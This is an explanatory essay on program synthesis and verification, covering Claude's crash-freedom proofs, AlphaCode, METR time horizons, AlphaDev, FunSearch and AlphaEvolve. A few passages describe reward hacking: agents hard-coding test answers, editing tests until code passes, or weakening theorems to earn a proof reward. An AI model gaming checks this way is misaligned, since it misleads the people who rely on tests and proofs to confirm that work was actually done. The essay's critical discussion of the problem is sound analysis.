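The second obstacle, which faster search would not have removed, is that somebody has to write the specification. For small tasks this can be as much work as writing the program. The specification for the larger of two numbers has three conditions, while the program makes a single comparison. An exact specification of a leap year is practically the same as the Python expression above. The Communications of the ACM article points out that synthesis loses much of its value if the programmer must spend much time and effort on a formal specification.

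Examples and ordinary language are easier to write than exact specifications, but they leave much more open. Marc Brockschmidt of Microsoft Research told the magazine that no system could be expected to turn "write an operating system" into something like Windows 10, because the request leaves out many of the speaker's assumptions. I think he is right about the request but less right about what a system can do with it. A system that has learned how people usually write software can fill in many of those assumptions, though it may fill in the wrong ones.

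People who wanted a guarantee often wrote the program themselves and then proved it correct, which was also slow. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that experts spent years on its specification before any proof mattered. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), its proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler.

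In 2019 Loaiza and colleagues did not expect such methods to produce code faster or more cheaply than ordinary programming in the near term. They thought people would use them only where reliability or security mattered a great deal.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

By October 2026 proofs had become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a program verification company, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proof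 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions at around 600,000 lines.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and report any crash. The libraries already had such tests because they were part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. A fuzz test checks the rule that a program must not crash, but only on the inputs it generates. The project turned each rule into a theorem that, on every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

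Claude then wrote a proof of each theorem, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it. Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that language models were well suited to this work. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. A proof assistant also reports where a proof fails, so the model can repair that step and keep the rest. As an evaluator, a proof checker has two advantages over a test suite. It covers every input, and it gives useful information about failed attempts.

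The proof attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude patched some of the faulty programs and then proved the new versions safe.

This work mostly proved things about existing programs rather than synthesising new ones, since people had already written the libraries. But AI agents can now write programs and prove things about them together. One agent wrote an interpreter for all 47 instructions of a basic RISC-V processor, along with formal specifications and machine-checked proofs for the parts that did pure calculation. People supplied the requirements and didn't intervene after that. Church and Manna would have recognised this as program synthesis, although the agent had to write its own formal specification.

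### What the proofs cover

The guarantees apply to 239 entry points, the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz runs the libraries. Code that those programs never reach could still crash. The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. They apply to compiled code, so a version compiled for an ordinary laptop's processor would need its own proof.

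A more important limit is that a program can give wrong answers without crashing. The faulty leap-year routine that treats 2100 as a leap year would easily pass a check for crashes, and so could a library that decodes every photograph as a black square. Ruling out such errors requires a specification of the right answer, which Claude had in at least one case. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used method of compressing data, conforms to the published standard.

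Even a program that has been proved correct depends on the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzz test of another version of zlib, which had proofs in the proof assistant Lean. In a passage quoted by jmason (2026), the post reports 105 million runs without a single memory error in the application's own code, a remarkable record for this kind of program. The test found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

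### Who chooses what to prove

For the 123 libraries, Anthropic and Theorem chose the property that a program must not crash, which came from the existing fuzz tests. EconoTimes credits Anthropic with turning those tests into formal statements, while РБК-Украина credits Claude. The property is unusually convenient because almost everybody wants it and it is the same for every program, whereas most of what people want from a program is specific to that program.

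A model can also write the specification, but then somebody needs to check it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, give an example from mathematics. A system had to translate the false claim "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system's translation made *x* a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable, and a checker would rightly accept the proof.

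One agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. Training could make this worse, because an agent rewarded whenever a proof succeeds can earn the reward by weakening the theorem. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company Succinct had Claude write both the theorems and the proofs for a cryptographic method, but people still audited the theorems by hand.

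An experiment from December 2026 gives some idea of how much a specification helps a model. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns errors that break a program's intended rules without necessarily making it crash. The researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to find 21 known bugs of this kind in the original code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code and then reason through an informal proof, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

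The second figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers knew which rule each bug had broken. A developer looking for unknown bugs would have to supply many rules without knowing which mattered. Models are also getting better at inferring the rules themselves. When reviewing the code without being given a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that improvement may come from memory, since the newer models could recall many of the older bugs. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

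## Language models that write code: from AlphaCode to the agents of 2026

Most programmers start from a description in ordinary language and perhaps a few examples, rather than an exact specification. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was the first system to turn such descriptions into programs well enough to compete with people in programming contests. It relied largely on guessing, generating up to a million candidate programs per problem. The coding agents of 2026 need far fewer guesses because they are better trained and can run and correct their own code.

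### AlphaCode's million guesses

In one problem from the contest website Codeforces, a program receives two strings of letters and must determine whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The problem defines the right answer without hinting at how to compute it. AlphaCode's program works backwards from the end of both strings. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. Otherwise it drops the last two letters of the first string, the one that Backspace replaces and the one it deletes. Given "ababa" and "bb", it drops "ba" twice, leaving only "a", and answers no.

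DeepMind first trained a language model on 715 GB of public code from GitHub. It then trained the model on about 13,000 contest problems and the solutions people had submitted, each labeled correct or incorrect. When DeepMind gave the model a new problem, it attached the "correct" label so that the model would imitate the correct solutions. All the training data was older than the test problems.

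For each new problem, AlphaCode followed four steps:

1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. It received random hints about method and difficulty, which made the programs more varied.
2. AlphaCode ran every program on the examples in the problem statement and discarded the ones that failed, usually about 99% of them.
3. Thousands of programs could remain, many of which did the same thing. A separate model invented more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
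4. AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

AlphaCode had no correct outputs for the invented inputs, so it could not check directly which group of programs was right. It relied on correct programs agreeing with each other, while incorrect ones tend to make different mistakes. This fails when many programs make the same mistake.

DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports an average ranking in the top 54.3%. AlphaCode mostly solved the easier problems. Two years later, AlphaCode 2 kept the same basic procedure but used Google's newer Gemini Pro model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes one addition, a scoring model that picked the most promising program from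 each of the ten largest groups.

### What a learned prior does to the search

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a search starts with, before it has tested any candidates. AlphaCode's prior came from its training on human code. Its vocabulary had 8,000 tokens, so there are about 10^781 possible texts of 200 tokens. Suppose we want one particular program among them, and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 95%. The chance of writing the whole program correctly is then

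0.95^200 ≈ 1 in 28,500

A million samples would contain the program about 35 times. At 90% per token, the chance per sample falls to about 1 in 1.4 billion, so a million samples would almost certainly miss it. The odds are better on real problems, which have many correct solutions, but the example shows why a slightly better model can help more than a huge number of extra guesses.

DeepMind's measurements support the same conclusion. A smaller version of AlphaCode that skipped the GitHub training solved 10.5% of a set of new problems with 100,000 samples per problem. With the GitHub training, it solved 12.4% with only 1,000. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 1,000 to a million raised the best version's score only from 21.0% to 34.2%.

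The model did more than copy, since no complete solution in the training data would have solved any of these problems. However, it is more likely to produce the kinds of programs that people write, so a good program that looks nothing like human code may never appear among its samples.

### Learning from tests and repairing mistakes

AlphaCode learned from programs that people had already written. Newer models also learn from their own attempts, through reinforcement learning with automatic tests.

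Reinforcement learning only works if some attempts succeed. If a model writes 64 programs for a problem and each has a 1% chance of success, there is a 47% chance that at least one passes. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, more than 99.99% of batches contain no success to learn from. AlphaZero could start from random play because some random games end in a win, but random programs almost never pass a useful test. Training on human code gives the model enough early successes for reinforcement learning to begin.

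Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures of AI ability, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Progress did not speed up on a test where models had no external tools, although there was too little earlier data to be sure. These results fit the idea that automatic checking caused much of the acceleration, but they don't prove it, since AI companies also put particular effort into programming and mathematics.

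The other major change was that models began to receive the results of running their programs. AlphaCode wrote each program from start to finish and never revised it. Human contestants run their code, find mistakes and fix them, and coding agents do the same. Agents can also search existing files, which makes them useful for changing large programs.

SWE-bench, a standard test of this ability, gives an agent the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report. The agent has to find the cause and write a change that passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years.

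Harder tests have followed. In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported early results from MirrorCode, in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. In one task, an agent rewrote a 16,000-line program.

MirrorCode has an unusually good specification, because the existing program determines what the new one should do. METR suggested that this might help explain why agents did better on MirrorCode than on METR's other tasks, as *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes. AI companies may also have trained their models on similar tasks.

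### How METR measures time horizons

A benchmark can't measure further improvement once models score nearly 100% on it. METR therefore measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as 2 hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. We can write the curve as

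p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is always one half.

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 4 hours. If the two figures are exactly 16 and 4, *b* is 1, and the curve gives success rates of 67% on 8-hour tasks and 94% on 1-hour tasks, reaching 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

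The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon refer to how long people take, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do any two days of an employee's work, because METR's participants are new to each task, while an employee may have known the code for years.

| When | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude Opus 3 | about 4 minutes |
| March 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 1.5 hours |
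| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The November figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added harder tasks because METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In the table, time horizons rise from 4 minutes to 27 hours in 32 months, which is nearly the same rate, at one doubling every 3.7 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

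Figures for individual models are much less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and seldom require careful use of limited resources, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR itself listed these differences from real work. It also rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average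 was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

These are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary work. But Witkin goes too far in dismissing the measure. A 400-fold increase on well-defined programming tasks is important in itself, and it is far too large for noise in the human completion times to explain.

### Requirements that nobody writes down

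A request for software usually leaves many choices open. Suppose a small program depends on ten choices the user never mentions, and the model guesses each correctly 90% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 100 choices, a model that guesses each correctly 99% of the time still has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. This is one reason a model can be excellent at small requests and still disappoint on a large project.

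METR's November tests included a task of this kind, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of what makes an evaluation useful to an expert is hard to put in a prompt or an automatic test. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

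*Exploring the capabilities spike* gives some evidence against explaining where agents excel by how easy a task is to check. Its author used GPT-5.4 to rate METR's older tasks on various properties and compared the ratings with how difficult the tasks were for AI. The results suggested that no simple, measurable property explained very well where agents excel. But every task in that collection has clear success criteria and automatic scoring, so the study can't reveal much about tasks that are hard to check.

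### Code that other people must maintain

A bug fix can pass every test and still make a program harder to maintain. Suppose a calendar library already has a correct leap-year routine, but an agent fixes a bug by writing a second one in another file. Both work, so the tests pass. If the library later has to support a different calendar, a programmer may update one routine and miss the other.

Open-source maintainers look for such problems before accepting a change. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions. That result dates from April 2026 or earlier, so the newest models may do better. Even so, a nearly perfect SWE-bench score does not mean that a project would accept nearly every change.

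The size of a codebase is probably not the main difficulty, since an agent could rewrite 16,000 lines in the MirrorCode test. But the agent only had to reproduce the program's behaviour, not write code that a team could keep changing for the next five years.

### The same task, attempted again

METR also found that GPT-5 was inconsistent across attempts at the same task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

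Which of these figures matters depends on the evaluator. If a reliable test can pick out a good attempt, the user can run the agent six times and keep the one that works, much as AlphaCode did with its samples. A user who can't tell which attempts work needs the agent to succeed every time. Running the agent repeatedly doesn't help with the third of tasks on which it always failed.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

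When DeepMind checked AlphaCode's early results, it found that many programs that had passed all the tests were wrong. Its researchers took 50 problems that a model had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each. On the original contest data, 62% of these programs were wrong, compared with 30% on HumanEval and 60% on APPS, two popular benchmarks.

DeepMind made more tests by slightly altering existing inputs, and kept a new test only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output on it. This brought the total to about 200 tests per problem. After DeepMind also removed problems with too few tests, the share of passing programs that were wrong fell to 4%. However, 46% of passing programs were either wrong or too slow for the contest's time limit.

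A larger search makes weak tests more of a problem, because a system that writes a million programs has far more chances to produce a wrong one that passes. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing the tests can then make such programs more common. If 10% of a model's attempts are correct and another 5% pass despite being wrong, a third of the rewarded programs are wrong.

Agents can also exploit a test more directly. A leap-year program that stores the answers for the years in the test file would get a perfect score. An agent with permission to edit the tests could change them until its program passed. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent earns the score without doing the intended job. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for it before publishing a time horizon, so even its automatically scored tasks need some human judgement.

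### How quickly the gaps are closing

The best evidence that agents are improving at real work comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents of October did better on the longer tasks than the agents of March did on tasks half as long. This is a considerable improvement under the conditions that METR's critics care about, because real tasks come with unclear instructions and old code. Progress was uneven. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour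 research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

Anthropic's evidence is more favourable. By May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Many employees thought that Claude's code had been worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 but was about as good by mid-2026. They were judging whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it, which matters directly for maintenance. However, another copy of Claude decided which tasks had succeeded, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the agent. The comparison of code quality is based on opinion, and Anthropic's staff did not fully agree.

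Naam accepts that agents are improving but thinks METR's chart greatly exaggerates what they can do reliably. He calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the difference comes from how METR measures time, since someone who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster than METR's participants. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated length about three times the OpenAI figure.

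OpenAI's figures suggest how both sides could be right. In March, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success in half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. In October it cut them by only a little over a third, from 0.85 to 0.54, so the agents had improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. If this pattern also holds for tasks of a few minutes, the length of task that agents can complete half the time will have grown much faster than the length they can complete 80% of the time. Growth in the 50% length helps companies that can easily check the results, but companies that have to trust the agent need the 80% length to grow.

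### Whether the specification problem has gone away

Language models have removed a large part of the specification problem. Someone who asks for code no longer has to explain that 1900 was not a leap year, or that a sorted list must keep all the original items. Many people have written about these things, so the model can supply the missing details.

A language model can't learn from public code what only one user knows, such as whether a particular company wants to file Grace Brewster Hopper under "Hopper" or "Brewster". The user still has to supply that information, but can now do so in conversation, often after seeing a first version of the program.

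This resembles Sketch's method, with the user as the verifier. The model proposes a program, the user points out something wrong, and the model tries again. This is much easier than writing a specification in advance, because people often recognise a mistake they would never have thought to rule out. But Sketch's verifier could prove, within its limits, that no counterexample remained, while a user stops when nothing looks wrong. That is good enough for a column of 200 names, which one person can read in a few minutes, but nobody can check a 16,000-line program so easily.

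Anthropic describes a similar change in its own work, where people now give Claude a goal and no longer have to explain the method. They still choose the goal, and Anthropic considers Claude much weaker at that. The conversation between user and model helps least when the program is itself a learning system, because the user must train each version before finding out what is wrong with it.

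## Program writing run as a game: AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

Coding agents learn from human code, so their success is little evidence of whether a game-playing system could write programs. DeepMind tested that directly in 2023 with AlphaDev, an extension of AlphaZero that writes short sorting routines by playing a game. DeepMind's later systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve replaced the game-playing system with a language model but kept the automatic scoring. AlphaEvolve has since sped up some of the code that trains Gemini, the family of Google language models that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits.

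### The rules of AssemblyGame

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a single-player game called AssemblyGame. The player writes a program in assembly language, where each instruction is one basic step for the processor, such as copying a number or comparing two numbers.

- The state is the program so far, together with the contents of the processor's memory and registers after it runs that program on a set of test inputs.
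- A move adds one legal instruction to the end of the program.
- The reward combines correctness, which depends on how the outputs compare with the right answers, and speed.

The game stops after a limited number of moves. A correct, fast program wins, while a wrong or slow one loses.

AlphaDev chooses its moves as AlphaZero does, but its network predicts correctness and speed separately. Predicting speed saves a lot of work, because timing a program properly means running it many times on several machines. AlphaDev needed real timings for fewer than 1 in 50,000 of the programs it generated.

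DeepMind compared the results with the best human routines. These are the numbers of instructions when AlphaDev aimed for the shortest program:

| Routine | Best human version | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3 numbers | 18 | 17 |
| Sort exactly 4 numbers | 28 | 28 |
| Sort exactly 5 numbers | 46 | 42 |
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 33 | 21 |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 66 | 37 |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 115 | 63 |

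In one case, the search removed an instruction from the human routine for sorting three numbers, A, B and C. Part of that routine computes the smallest of all three. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so computing the smaller of A and B is enough. The shorter code is correct only because of that earlier step.

A shorter program is not always much faster. When AlphaDev optimized for speed instead of length, its routines for sorting up to three, four or five numbers ran only 4% to 6% faster than the human-written ones.

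The researchers translated the routines for sorting exactly three, four and five numbers into C++. For five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction version over the 42-instruction one because it gave better C++ code. LLVM's standard C++ library, which millions of people use, adopted the routines, the first changes to that part of the library in over a decade. The new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers, but about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, where they handle only part of the sorting.

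### Why sorting suited a game player

AlphaDev could test its sorting routines completely. A program that only compares and moves numbers behaves the same way on 1, 2, 3 as on 10, 500, 9000, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties, and five numbers in 541. A routine that sorts all 541 correctly will sort any five numbers, so a test that takes a fraction of a second proves the routine correct.

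The programs were also short. The researchers used brute force to prove that no program with fewer than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. This meant covering about 10^32 programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. Brute force was infeasible for four or more numbers. AlphaDev examined at most 12 million programs, while a search based on random changes examined as many as 31 trillion.

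Neither advantage lasts as programs grow. Twenty numbers can come in more than 2 × 10^18 orders, too many to test a sorting routine on all of them. DeepMind also applied AlphaDev to a routine that decodes numbers in a common data format, and it produced a version that ran about three times as fast as the human one. The correctness score for that task came from 80 examples of typical use, so a perfect score was weaker evidence that the routine was correct. Large software has far more possible inputs, and AlphaDev would have to build it one instruction at a time, without knowledge of how people write programs.

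A further experiment suggests that the game player was not always necessary. When DeepMind started the random search from a nearly optimal program, the search matched AlphaDev on the routines for exactly three, four and five numbers, and used less computing. AlphaDev still did better on routines with branches, where the random search tended to get stuck near its starting point. When a good program already exists, a system that makes sensible edits to it might therefore do better than one that starts from nothing.

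### FunSearch

A language model can supply such edits. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which keeps a store of programs and repeatedly prompts a language model for better ones. Each prompt contains two programs from the store, labeled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the heading of version 2 with no code beneath it. The model fills in version 2, an evaluator runs it, and FunSearch adds it to the store if it works. Higher-scoring programs are more likely to appear in later prompts.

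A search like this can easily fill its store with variations on one mediocre idea, so FunSearch divides the store into separate "islands". Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving one.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. Lines that leave one side of the grid come back on the other. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and FunSearch found a cap set of 512, larger than any previously known. It took about a million samples from the model, and only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

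In FunSearch, the model wrote only the function that decides which points to try first. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, a fixed part that adds points one at a time and skips any that would complete a line. Any such function that runs properly produces a valid cap set, so the score is the size of the set. This avoids the problem of near misses, because a bad function still gives a small cap set and a slightly better one gives a slightly larger set.

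Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that for FunSearch to work well, a problem needs an efficient evaluator, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and a separate part of the program to improve. They thought theorem proving did not qualify, because it was unclear how to give a failed proof a useful score.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on the same principle but can change hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch managed 10 to 20. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

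1. A user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its store and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. A fast model makes most of the suggestions, and a slower, stronger one makes occasional better ones.
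4. The evaluator runs the new program, usually on easy tests first so that bad candidates drop out early.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the program with its scores, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, compared with FunSearch's million. Its stronger model is probably part of the reason, since AlphaEvolve benefits from larger models and FunSearch did not. The loop also improves the results, which were clearly worse when the researchers kept giving Gemini the original program instead of the improved ones.

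Unlike AlphaDev, which trains a network on the problem, AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged and improves only the programs it stores. A discovery about one problem therefore doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at the next, unless Google uses that discovery to train or run a later model.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 matrices, so using Strassen's method on the grid and again on the smaller matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Some earlier methods used fewer than 49, but they don't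 work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices, which is where most of the benefit lies.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method by editing a program that searches for such methods. It started with a standard program that adjusts numbers gradually to reduce an error, much as a neural network's training does. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, changed how the numbers were adjusted, and introduced a penalty that pushed them towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

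This is close to an AI writing a learning system, the case where evaluation seemed hardest. It worked because each run was short enough to repeat many times and a computer can check exactly whether the resulting method multiplies matrices correctly.

The practical value of the discovery is modest. Using it at every level of recursion to multiply 4,096 × 4,096 complex matrices would take about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that one complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the new method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications for real matrices. Other researchers soon answered that objection by finding a method that uses 48 multiplications and no complex numbers. But Davis also notes that multiplications seldom make up most of the work in a practical calculation.

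DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis complains that DeepMind described only the problems with improved results and did not report how many attempts or how much human work those results took. These omissions make it hard to predict how AlphaEvolve would do on a new problem, but anyone can check the improvements.

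### Savings in Google's data centres

Google's data centres constantly assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of processors while it still has plenty of memory can't accept more jobs, so the memory goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula that scores each machine with room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to a machine with a high score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 GB free, so *c* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A, although B has more free memory, because a job that uses up B's processors would leave most of that memory unused.

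Google tested candidates in a simulator built from records of past jobs, and then on recent jobs that the search had not seen. After Google deployed the formula everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A bad formula could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without room for it, because the existing scheduler had already excluded those machines. As with cap sets, people had set up the problem so that every candidate was valid and candidates differed only in quality.

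### How much the Gemini loop feeds back

Gemini's training relies on *kernels*, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Google's chips. A kernel has to split large matrices into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve improved the rule for choosing the pieces, using an evaluator that measured the kernel's running time on real chips. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

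These two percentages give a rough idea of how much more there was to gain. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time. For this to save 1% of the training time, the kernel must originally have accounted for about 5.3% of it, so even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5.3%.

The saving feeds back because cheaper training helps Google build the next Gemini, and AlphaEvolve can then use that model to look for more savings. Yudkowsky's compiler arithmetic gives an estimate. Suppose, generously, that a 1% gain in training makes the next search 1% more productive. Then *g* and *k* are both 0.01, and the total gain is

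0.01 / (1 − 0.01) = 1.0101%

The feedback adds about a hundredth of a percentage point. Including the 0.7% from the data centres raises the initial gain to about 1.7% and the feedback's contribution to about 0.03 percentage points. This is a real loop of AI improving AI, but almost all of the benefit comes from the original discovery.

Repeated discoveries could add up to much more, though halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%. The estimate also covers only computing. Novikov and colleagues report that the kernel work took days instead of several months of engineering, which may well be worth more to Google than the 1%. A better Gemini could also find kinds of improvement that the current one misses, which would make *k* larger. In 2025 the researchers described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle of the loop took months.

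### Results from 2026

Google now uses this kind of search much more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls it a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the AlphaEvolve system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain was far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training more efficient.

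Znews' *Google gây sốc* reports that AlphaEvolve also raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers, some of which had stood for 20 years. It raised the bound from 60 to 61 for the smallest number of party guests that guarantees either 3 who all know each other or 13 who are all strangers to each other. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes teams of agents that improve algorithms for quantum computers. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), the agents used Gemini 4 and proved their algorithms correct in Lean. A proof checker can therefore replace the exhaustive testing used for AlphaDev, without limiting the search to tiny programs.

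The method works without Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used another open-source version to find grids with as many ones as possible that avoid certain patterns.

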